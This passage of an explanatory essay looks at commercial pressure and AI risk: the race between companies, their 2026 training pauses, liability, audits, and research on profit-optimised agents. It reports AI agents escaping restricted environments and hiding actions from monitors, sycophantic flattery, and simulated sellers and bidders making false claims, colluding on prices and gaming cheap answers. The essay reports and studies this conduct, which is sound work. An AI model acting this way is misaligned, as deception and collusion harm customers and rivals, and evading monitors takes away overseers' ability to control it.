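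Tan gives Dario Amodei of Anthropic as one example of this reasoning, but Amodei (2026) rejects the description in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that his "Race to the Top" means setting an example that other companies feel pressure to follow, not rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He also insists in the essay that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is close to the saviour's reasoning applied to countries.

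### Whether a corporation resembles a misaligned AI

The companies in these models act much like the AI agents of the first account, pursuing one goal and treating everything else as a means or an obstacle. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made this comparison in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News. Elon Musk had imagined an AI told to pick strawberries that ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang suggested that technology executives find such a machine easy to imagine because their own companies behave like it. He argued that the machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing makes sense. A company's employees have insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it.

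Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to develop modern AI, and his colleagues draw a similar parallel in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They treat profit as a reward that gives companies a reason to look for loopholes. AI researchers call this problem reward mis-specification. Society wants useful products and lets companies keep the profits from them, but a company can also raise its profits by avoiding tax, hiding a defect or releasing lead into the air that other people breathe.

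A common reply is that companies usually profit by serving their customers well. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, told the Financial Times that people were prepared to switch platforms when they saw something that worked better, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). If customers can easily leave, a company has a strong reason not to sell them an agent that deletes their files. It has much less reason to protect people who never bought the agent but lose power when it disables their grid. The risk of losing customers also pushes every company to release its next model before its rivals do.

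The other reply is that firms consist of people and operate under law. Employees can object, resign or talk to journalists. Courts can fine a company or break it up, and legislatures can close a loophole once they notice it. A company can also write aims other than profit into its charter. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law balance a public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. None of this would apply to a machine that had escaped human control. A company also can't copy itself overnight, and it moves slowly enough for outsiders to react.

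These restraints have some effect, but it is uneven. Companies can usually replace an employee who resigns on principle, and they lobby to shape the laws meant to bind them. Refiners sold leaded petrol for decades despite government oversight and employees with consciences. The comparison with misaligned AI describes companies' incentives well, but it is a weaker guide to how hard a company would be to stop. It also makes firms look more single-minded than their conduct in 2026 suggests they are.

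### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must have in place before building more dangerous models. The policy had committed Anthropic to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, a new version in February dropped that commitment for cases in which Anthropic had no significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts, since how much caution a company promises depends on how far ahead it is.

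The US government forced some of the delays that followed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that the government had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. This is evidence that governments can hold back models, but not that companies would do so unprompted.

The voluntary pauses came after agents had attacked outside organisations during tests. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August and moved resources towards safety. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI stopped again in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet.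 On 28 September, it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Halting GPT-6.1 Astra fits the theory better than it may seem to, because much of the harm would have fallen on OpenAI's own business. OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behavior, and customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. The pauses in training are a better test of the theory, because the agents involved had mainly endangered outsiders.

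OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days in September over security concerns. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how the company set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and used them to escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

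Tan predicts that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of extinction, won't deter the race, because the winner still takes everything. The incidents of 2026 were far smaller than the disasters he has in mind. They led companies to stop for a while, but none of those companies left the race. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

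The clearest case of restraint without a fresh incident came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. WPXI quotes him as calling six weeks a "substantial" delay, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei described the delays as costly. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work and more than 100 others would follow. It adds that he presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

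Google's public position was different. On the day of Amodei's announcement, the Financial Times published an interview in which Kavukcuoglu said that "being at the frontier is priority zero". He also said that Google would keep people in charge of AI systems that help build their successors (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google had released four new versions of its Gemini models in recent months, and a company considering slowing down would have to take that pace into account.

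### Why companies ask for rules that bind them

In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide on the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. By late November, both were proposing limits on their own industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for shared safety standards, so that a cautious company isn't at a disadvantage, and for limits on how far AI's capability should exceed people's. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, both companies had acknowledged that they lose ground to competitors by slowing down.

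The race models explain such requests well. In the payoff table for the AGI race, each side would be better off if neither deployed, but neither wants to be the only one that waits. A law that binds both solves the problem. A private agreement might be illegal, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, notes that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and will need government support.

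Anthropic's figures suggest how much longer a company might wait if its competitors had to wait too. It has adopted a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. For legislation that would cover every frontier company, Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can be used in this way, according to Diario TI. The two rules don't cover exactly the same models, but the proposed legal delay is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has imposed on itself, which is what one would expect from a company worried about being overtaken.

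A company that wanted regulation to protect its position might do the same. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to its own advantage. Large companies can often afford to comply with rules more easily than small ones. But his proposed law would apply only to frontier developers, so it would do little to keep start-ups out unless they grew large enough to compete.

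### What a good name is worth

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay. It had joined the stock market only 11 days earlier, and Scripps News puts its value at around $1.3 trillion, so the rise was worth more than $150 billion. The headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) links the rise to the news, though one day's trading can't prove the connection. Investors may have thought that caution would prevent an expensive accident or please regulators, or that a six-week delay hardly mattered.

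If the delay did raise the share price, it was no sacrifice for shareholders. It would then show that restraint can be profitable, which is good news, but it wouldn't show what Anthropic would do if restraint cost it money. According to an analysis from Fudan University, some observers were already suspicious in June. They linked the company's call for a slowdown to its preparations to sell shares, because it had reportedly filed for the sale only days earlier.

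Reputation also matters when companies hire. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Still, a few hundred researchers whom every company wants to hire could influence safety more than millions of customers do.

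Companies that care about their reputation have the most reason to prevent failures that people can see. If every release carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, a company has a 90 per cent chance of making ten releases without one. A rival that spent heavily to cut the risk to 0.1 per cent would have a 99 per cent chance. Customers and investors would usually see no difference between the two, except that the careful company was slower. The July incidents gave companies a reason to protect their reputations because the incidents were embarrassing and public. That motive will be weaker after a few quiet months, even if the risk is no lower.

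Some of the restraint may simply have come from fear among the people in charge. Amodei wrote that a more capable swarm of agents, as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that such a swarm might take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Critics may doubt his forecast, but a chief executive who believes it has reason to hesitate even without a lawsuit or a falling share price. He counts harm that shareholders would leave out of the formula for the company's decision. That restraint depends on who runs the company, and shareholders can replace its leaders.

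### Liability, insurance and taxes

Liability is the usual legal way to make a company take into account the harm it does to others. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every safety law. But he says liability alone won't ensure safety, and in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi, he asks for "regulation in addition to existing product liability rules". Thezvi agrees that liability is vital but insufficient, because the incentives aren't aligned.

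In the invented release, the threat of a lawsuit adds at most $10 billion to the company's expected costs, although society's expected loss is $100 billion, because a court can take no more than the company has. Tan proposes a penalty for the side that deploys an unsafe AGI of twice D, the combined loss of both competitors. With the figures used above, that would be $20 trillion, but a company worth $1 trillion has no more reason to fear that bill than a $1 trillion one, since either would bankrupt it. Tan accepts that nobody could collect the penalty after an existential disaster. He still expects it to deter, because a company can't tell in advance whether a failure would be small enough for it to survive and pay for.

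His other remedy is to make the winner share the prize. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the winner has to hand over about 48 per cent of the prize, because coming second is then almost as good as winning. Sharing also works before any disaster, while there is still something to share. But a company is unlikely to promise half of its largest possible profit unless its rivals do the same.

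Compulsory insurance could make a company pay for the risk before a release. An insurer that covered the whole $10 trillion would charge at least $100 billion for a 1 per cent risk, and the company would cancel the release. But no insurer could pay out that much, so insurers would cap cover at a much lower figure, and the premium wouldn't reflect most of the risk. Insurance could still help prevent moderate accidents if insurers offered lower premiums in return for better safeguards. It doesn't seem to explain the pauses of 2026, which the companies said were for security and safety.

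A government could instead tax the risk. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) includes catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI and argues that a tax can make companies take into account the costs they impose on others. A charge of $90 billion would close the gap between the company's expected loss and society's. But setting it would require knowing that the risk was 1 per cent, and the company would have an incentive to claim that it was 0.1 per cent.

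Regulators can more easily make firms pay for the risks they create when there is something to measure. Faivre and Cen describe an electricity tariff in Ohio under which large data centres must pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Without this rule, other customers could end up paying for power lines that the data centres had asked for and never needed. Regulators can do this because the utility knows how much capacity each customer has reserved, but nobody has a comparable measurement of the chance that a new AI model will cause a disaster.

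### Whether audits can slow a race

Audits are meant to supply some of the missing information. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and OpenAI followed. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. An early review suggests that such audits are useful. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

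The blogger thezvi doubts that audits are backed by enough enforcement. The major companies already test their models before release, but it is less clear what happens when a model does badly. A company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. The blogger also thinks that evaluators have had less access than the companies promised, partly because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

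Audits could change the race if rivals trusted them. In the AGI example, a competitor should wait if it thinks the chance of its rival going ahead is below 20 per cent. It can't be that confident from the rival's press releases, but a respected evaluator inside the rival's offices might persuade it. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing more about rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous, so a public report that one company is progressing twice as fast as before could push the others to hurry. An evaluator would do more good by confirming that a company is keeping to an agreed limit, without publishing how close it is to the next breakthrough.

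## What happens when AI systems are optimised for profit

A company can do harm by releasing a model too early, and it can also build the pursuit of profit into the model itself. It can train the model on whatever sells or holds people's attention, or instruct it to make money without retraining it. It can also run many versions at once, drop those that lose money and copy those that earn most, without telling any of them the aim. Researchers have tried training, instruction and selection in simulated markets, and in each case some agents misled people or served them badly.

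### Training on what wins customers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the effects of training on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three settings. The title alludes to a Scott Alexander essay about competition that leaves all the competitors worse off. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics products from their Amazon descriptions, election campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. They wrote two versions of each text, and twenty simulated people commented on both and chose one. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all twenty, with a different life story for each.

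El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the version that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning that led to it, and throws the other version away. Text feedback does the same but also teaches the model to predict each person's comments, so that it can learn which parts of a message appealed. Training with text feedback minimises

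−log P(winning message) − the sum of log P(comment) over the 20 people,

where P is the probability that the model gives to those words. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the message is true. The simulated customers saw only the pitch, so an appealing invention earned as much as an appealing fact. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

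The table gives the results for text feedback. A model that gained nothing from training would win 50 per cent of its contests against the untrained version.

| Setting and model | Contests won after training | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
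| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in elections and encouraged harmful behaviour more often on social media. But the changes are smaller than the paper's headline figures suggest. The abstract reports a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, which is the relative increase when Qwen's rate on social media went from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. It also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training runs. In the sales setting, Qwen went from about 9 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 13 and gained almost no extra customers, so that case is weak evidence of a trade-off between honesty and success.

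The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou gave the simulated people only an age, sex, income and similar details instead of a life story, misleading sales pitches and populism still increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Another AI model, GPT-4o, labelled the messages, and its labels mostly matched those of human checkers on a sample of 100.

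When shown pairs of product descriptions written by Llama before and after training, real people chose the trained version 520 times out of 925, or 56 per cent, almost exactly what the simulation had predicted. This supports the finding that training made the descriptions more persuasive, but gives little indication of how long the gain would last among customers who received the product and found that it wasn't silicone.

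A version of this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

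OpenAI did not describe the change as an attempt to raise revenue, and a thumbs-up is not a purchase. Still, the rating measures whether somebody liked an answer at the time, much as El and Zou's simulated audience did. The update had done well in a trial with users, so OpenAI might well have kept it if the flattery had been milder and nobody had complained.

### Told to run a business

Most companies that use AI agents write instructions for them rather than training them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has them run a simulated vending-machine business for a year in a test called Vending-Bench. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, usually four agents run rival machines at the same location. Each agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and goes out of business if it fails to pay for ten days in a row. It buys stock, sets its own prices, and can email or trade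 with its rivals.

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails that agents sent each other in 20 of these simulated years. One of the researchers works at Andon Labs. The agents ran on 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and others from 2026. They were told to run the business profitably, and the researchers found nothing in the instructions that encouraged or discouraged deception or collusion.

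An AI classifier labelled each email, and a program checked its factual claims against the simulator's records. By this method, 12.6 per cent of the emails contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. Such emails appeared in all 20 simulations and in 59 of the 79 businesses. About 65 per cent were false claims, and about 21 per cent were attempts to collude. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to Gemini 3 Pro that they both charge $2.50 for standard snacks and $3 for water, saying that low prices were reducing everyone's profits. Agreements like this between real firms are illegal in many countries because they make customers pay more. The owners of both machines would have gained from the agreement, so an owner who cared only about profit would have had no reason to object to the agent's conduct.

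Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. A second AI judge read summaries of the agents' reasoning for the 218 suspect emails that had them, and found an explicit intention to mislead or collude in only 33. Most of those were about collusion, and none of the 131 false factual claims it examined came with a stated intention to deceive. But it also found 69 emails that looked innocent even though the agent's reasoning showed that it knew it was misrepresenting something. Agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked against their bank records. In 73 per cent of those cases, they had read the records within the previous simulated day.

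A rival who receives a false email may not care whether the sender meant to deceive, but the sender's intent matters a good deal for the remedy. A careless agent needs a rule to check its records before writing, whereas one that intends to collude needs a reason not to.

Li and colleagues also looked for conditions that went with misconduct. It tended to be mutual, as an agent had 1.65 times the odds of sending a rival a suspect email if one of the last five emails from that rival had been suspect. The odds were 1.58 times as high when an agent was short of stock, though this link was weaker when other AI models did the judging. Suspect emails became rarer as the year went on. The more capable models did no better or worse than the others, and they didn't single out weaker ones.

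Twelve of the models had also run the business alone. They made an average profit of $3,076 without competitors and $1,447 with them, and nine of the twelve earned less in competition. Lower profits are to be expected when four machines share the same customers. The comparison covers profit and survival but not deception, so it can't show that competition made the agents less honest. The researchers also didn't test whether an agent's false emails earned it any money.

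The rate of 12.6 per cent is uncertain. Judges from two other model families gave rates of 11.5 and 10.4 per cent. In a sample of 50 emails that one of the researchers labelled by hand, the first stage of the classifier missed about four in ten of the bad ones, so the true rate could be higher. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 per cent, but some models had sent only a few dozen emails, so any ranking of the models is unreliable.

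In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an instruction to be honest would stop AI merchants from inventing features in their product listings. Each merchant saw some of its product's real features and all of its rivals' listings, and buyers preferred listings with more attractive features. Even with the instruction, the merchants' fabrication rates under competitive pressure were between 63 and 80 per cent, depending on the model. No wording solved the problem for every model. These rates aren't comparable with those in the vending test, because here a merchant could compete on almost nothing except the features it listed. They do suggest that a general instruction to be honest is a weak restraint when the rest of the task encourages dishonesty.

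### Copying whatever earns most

An agent that keeps notes on what works can change its own instructions over time. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) built 50 scenarios in which two AI agents bid for a client's contract. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders claimed. A second copy of GPT-4o counted the false claims, using information about each bidder's real abilities, costs and timetable. After a session, a bidder read the transcript, reflected on the result and rewrote its instructions before bidding again.

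In the runs where nobody had given the six models permission to deceive, they won between 2 and 10 per cent of their bids before rewriting their instructions and between 20 and 48 per cent afterwards. The share of their turns that contained a falsehood also rose for every model, in GPT-5's case from 64 to 78 per cent. The researchers conclude that deception emerges as agents evolve, but the agents rewrote their instructions only once per run, and they were already making at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions before that. The rewriting made an existing behaviour more frequent.

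Ying and colleagues also guided some agents towards honesty and others towards deception. One honesty-guided model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, won every contract, but deceptive strategies seemed to carry over better to new scenarios. Qwen won all nine of these after learning to deceive and about six after learning to be honest. Even this comparison between honesty and deception is unclear, because the honesty-guided Gemini made more separate false claims per session than agents without guidance, though in fewer of its turns. The researchers interpret this as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but by their own definition of the measure, it means that the agent wasn't honest.

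All these bidders knew they were trying to win. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (October 2026) created populations of 20 agents without that knowledge, which did long multiplications and subtractions for money. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. If it went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, with a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory and never learned the rules or how they had done.

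There were two markets. In one, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent that was right with probability a earned on average

100 − 500 × (1 − a)

per round and made a profit only if it was right more than 80 per cent of the time. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for each token, the short piece of text in which a model writes. Any answer longer than 100 tokens therefore lost money.

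| | Correct in round 1 | Correct in round 25 | Tokens in round 1 | Tokens in round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market that fines errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Market that charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No market, agents replaced at random | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The charge for tokens led to wrong answers, although no rule rewarded them. The model calculates better when it writes out its working, so prompts that saved money by keeping answers short also made its calculations worse. One surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs of this market, all 20 final agents descended from a single ancestor. At the end, the average answer was 160 tokens long and still lost 60 units, so the agents were still under pressure to write less.

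Agents in the population without a market also became more accurate, perhaps because a model that rewords a prompt tends to make it more elaborate. That drift may explain part of the improvement in the market that fined errors. It also makes the collapse in the other market more striking, because selection there had to overcome the drift.

Companies do something similar when they try several prompts, drop those that cost too much and copy the rest. A manager who did this could unintentionally end up with an agent that cut corners, and an auditor would find no plan to cheat in the agent's reasoning. But the simulated market paid for any answer, right or wrong, so it represents cases in which the buyer can't or doesn't check the work. A real calculating service that was wrong nine times out of ten would soon lose its customers. Pilgrim and colleagues also used only one model and one kind of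 sum, and they measured accuracy, not deception.

### Making false claims expensive

If markets can select for bad conduct, different rules might select against it. In the arithmetic experiment, fining errors was enough to produce accurate agents. Sellers in an ordinary market are harder to fine because they know more about the goods than anyone else.

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested a remedy for false advertising by AI sellers. The sellers chose whether to make a high-quality or a low-quality product and which quality to advertise. AI buyers learned the real quality only after paying. Both buyers and sellers ran on GPT-4o. In the basic version, buyers' ratings were the only check on sellers. In the other, a seller could also attach a warrant, a deposit it lost if a buyer challenged the product and the advertised quality turned out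 to be false.

| What the seller does | Profit per item sold |
|---|---|
| Sells low quality as low quality | $1 |
| Sells high quality as high quality | $4 |
| Sells low quality as high quality | $6 |
| Does so under a warrant, and a buyer challenges | −$2 |

The deposit on a product advertised as high quality was $8. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability q, a seller who lies under warrant earns 6 − 8q dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from honestly selling a high-quality product whenever q is above a quarter. Buyers have good reason to challenge a false claim, since doing so costs them $1 and wins them $8. Sellers can still lie without a warrant, so the scheme also relies on buyers distrusting products that lack one.

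With ratings alone, sellers passed off low quality as high in an average of 45.8 sales per run, or roughly one in eight. Warrants cut the average to 14.0, about one in 33, while total sales, sellers' profits and buyers' gains all rose.

Lei and colleagues then put the sellers under pressure through messages in their shared channel. With ratings alone, the sellers made between 7 and 10 counterfeit sales per run, whichever message they received. Warrants reduced this to none when the messages were about rising platform fees and to 1.0 when they were about debt. When the messages described a price war, warrants hardly helped, with 8.0 counterfeit sales against 9.8 without them.

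The researchers think that a price war weakens warrants by reducing the profit from honest selling. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the platform fixed all prices, the payoffs never changed, and the price war existed only in the messages. Either talk of a price war changed how the agents sold, or the result was due to chance, which is quite possible with five runs that varied a great deal. In a real price war, a lower price would reduce profit by the same amount for an honest seller of high-quality goods as for a cheat, so the threshold of a quarter would not change. The problem would begin when the price fell below the cost of making the good product, because selling it honestly would then lose money, while a lie that buyers seldom challenged could still be profitable.

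There was much less cheating in the runs with pressure messages than in the basic version without messages, perhaps because the sellers could now talk to each other. The baseline for the near-zero results was therefore much lower than 45.8.

A warrant works only if somebody can establish what the buyer received. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for platforms that can't do this and see only complaints, some of them mistaken. If D is the rate of complaints about a merchant and r is its reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty to its reputation is

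c × (1 + λr) × (D − τ), or nothing if D is below τ.

Complaints up to the threshold τ, about 7.5 per cent in this market, carry no penalty, because even an honest merchant would receive some. The constant c sets the overall severity of the penalty. The factor containing λ makes the penalty heavier for merchants with a good reputation, because buyers check a trusted seller's claims less and so complain less often when it lies. With λ at about 3.6, the penalty for the same excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large for a merchant with a perfect reputation as for one with none.

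The AI merchants invented features freely when lying carried no penalty, and much less when it lost them sales. But the penalty changed their behaviour mainly when each fall in reputation was followed by a short note prompting the merchant to reconsider what it had been doing. Stating the rule in the instructions didn't have the same effect. Some of these agents apparently had to be told to ask why they were losing money, which human traders usually do unprompted.

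Warrants and reputation penalties both depend on a cheated buyer who can object. They do much less to protect people outside the sale who are harmed by it. They also wouldn't do much to stop two vending machines from agreeing on a price, because both machines describe their snacks accurately.

### From simulated shops to real ones

None of these agents had to seek power to behave harmfully. The trained models repeated what had pleased an audience, and the vending agents tried to sell snacks. The arithmetic agents could not have planned anything, since they had no memory and no representation of the market they were in. The experiments therefore support the second account's claim that commercial pressure can produce harmful behaviour by itself. They are only modest evidence against the first account, because a test for false product claims will not usually show whether an agent would also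 seize control of something.

The harm was also minor. Simulated customers bought the wrong watch case or paid too much for water, and in a real market most of them could have complained or gone elsewhere. None of these experiments shows damage on the scale of a city, let alone a civilisation. An argument that such harm could lead to catastrophe would have to explain how it could grow and why people would be unable to refuse it, and a higher rate of false claims in a simulation doesn't explain either.

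Small effects can still add up to a lot of ordinary harm. If the rise in misleading pitches from 0.9 to 1.3 per cent held across 100 million product listings, about 400,000 more listings would mislead buyers. Simulated customers may also become more realistic as people let AI agents do their shopping. El and Zou point out that a seller's model would then need to persuade another model, as theirs learned to do.

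There is little evidence from products in use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) surveyed generative AI papers from five large AI companies and six American universities up to March 2025. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial use. The companies hold records of how their systems behave with customers and have commercial reasons not to publish bad news. Outsiders sometimes learn of problems through the courts. Character.ai, which sells chatbot companions, has faced lawsuits alleging that it made its bots addictive by design and that they encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

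Strauss and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers structured access to these records. Researchers could then compare a model's honesty with real rather than simulated customers before and after a company started training it on sales or engagement. They could also check whether an agent that misleads people earns more over a year, once refunds and lost customers are counted. If it doesn't, the company has a selfish reason to fix it, but otherwise the company will have to choose between the agent's honesty and its earnings.

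## How profitable automation could end human control

The pursuit of profit could endanger civilisation only if people lost the power to refuse what companies and governments do to them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how that could happen without any AI system planning it. They argue that institutions serve people fairly well largely because institutions can't run without people, and that automation gradually weakens this need through individually sensible decisions.

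### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking, suing or boycotting, and also without trying, because institutions need their work and money. A coffee grower, a lorry driver and a barista work because they are paid, and their customer can buy coffee because she earns a wage too. According to Kulveit and colleagues, pay for work has stayed at around 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, most of that pay would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what wage earners want. People would also lose some of their deliberate influence, because a strike puts no pressure on an employer who doesn't need the strikers.

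States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that this need pushed governments to build schools and extend political rights. Even when South Korea and Taiwan were autocracies, their governments had to educate their workers, which helped both countries become democracies within two generations. AI could draft and interpret laws so complicated that citizens would need another AI to understand their rights.

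They argue that beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on. A belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems that write and recommend most of what people read could keep such a belief alive for longer. Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and even other companies' models now adopt the personality after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread because people found it entertaining, so it is weak evidence that a culture could survive without people to pass it on.

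### From a claims office to the treasury

Suppose an insurer employs 1,000 claims handlers at $60,000 a year each, and an AI system can do the same work for $10,000 per job. Replacing them saves $50 million a year. A rival that keeps its handlers has to charge more or earn less, so it soon does the same. Students then stop training for the job, which makes it harder for any insurer to return to human handlers.

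Each handler paid $15,000 a year in tax. If the insurer keeps the whole saving as profit and pays 20 per cent tax on it, the government collects $10,000 a post instead. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models this shift for the European Union, where taxes fall more heavily on labour than on capital. It finds that automation raises tax receipts by growing the economy, but that receipts rise less than output.

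Suppose that many industries do what the insurer did, and that growth eventually more than makes up for the lost revenue. The finance ministry has $5 billion a year to spend on one of two projects. A training scheme would raise revenue from taxes on people's work by 4 per cent, and new power lines for data centres would raise revenue from taxes on AI companies by 4 per cent. These figures are invented.

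| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from people's work | $150 billion | $30 billion |
| Tax from AI companies | $50 billion | $220 billion |
| Extra tax from the training scheme | $6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Extra tax from the power lines | $2 billion | $8.8 billion |

A ministry that looks only at revenue funds the training before automation and switches to the power lines afterwards. It can afford the training more easily than before, but the training no longer pays for itself. Ministers also want to win elections, so revenue is only one of the pressures on them. Still, nobody in the example set out to weaken the public, and each decision made sense to the person who made it.

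Countries that live on oil revenue already face something like the right-hand column. In Saudi Arabia and Oman, oil money has paid for public services and jobs while leaving citizens with little say in government. This is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI by the token, compares a future state funded by AI with Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela, but its claim that most of their citizens live in abject poverty is a poor description of the first two.

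*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) mentions Norway as a counterexample, because it is a democracy that puts its oil profits into a fund for the public. Norway's democratic institutions were in place before it found oil. This supports the token-tax paper's advice to pass such taxes early, while governments still depend on workers.

*Resolving the automation paradox* also estimates that in all twelve industrialised economies it examined, workers' share of income is above the level that would maximise their wages. Automation could therefore reduce their share and still raise their pay. This is compatible with the theory of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect wages to rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete. Rising wages over the next few years would fit both views, so their theory is hard to test early. Some of the measures they propose would provide better evidence,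 such as the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes and the amount it spends without supervision.

### The production web

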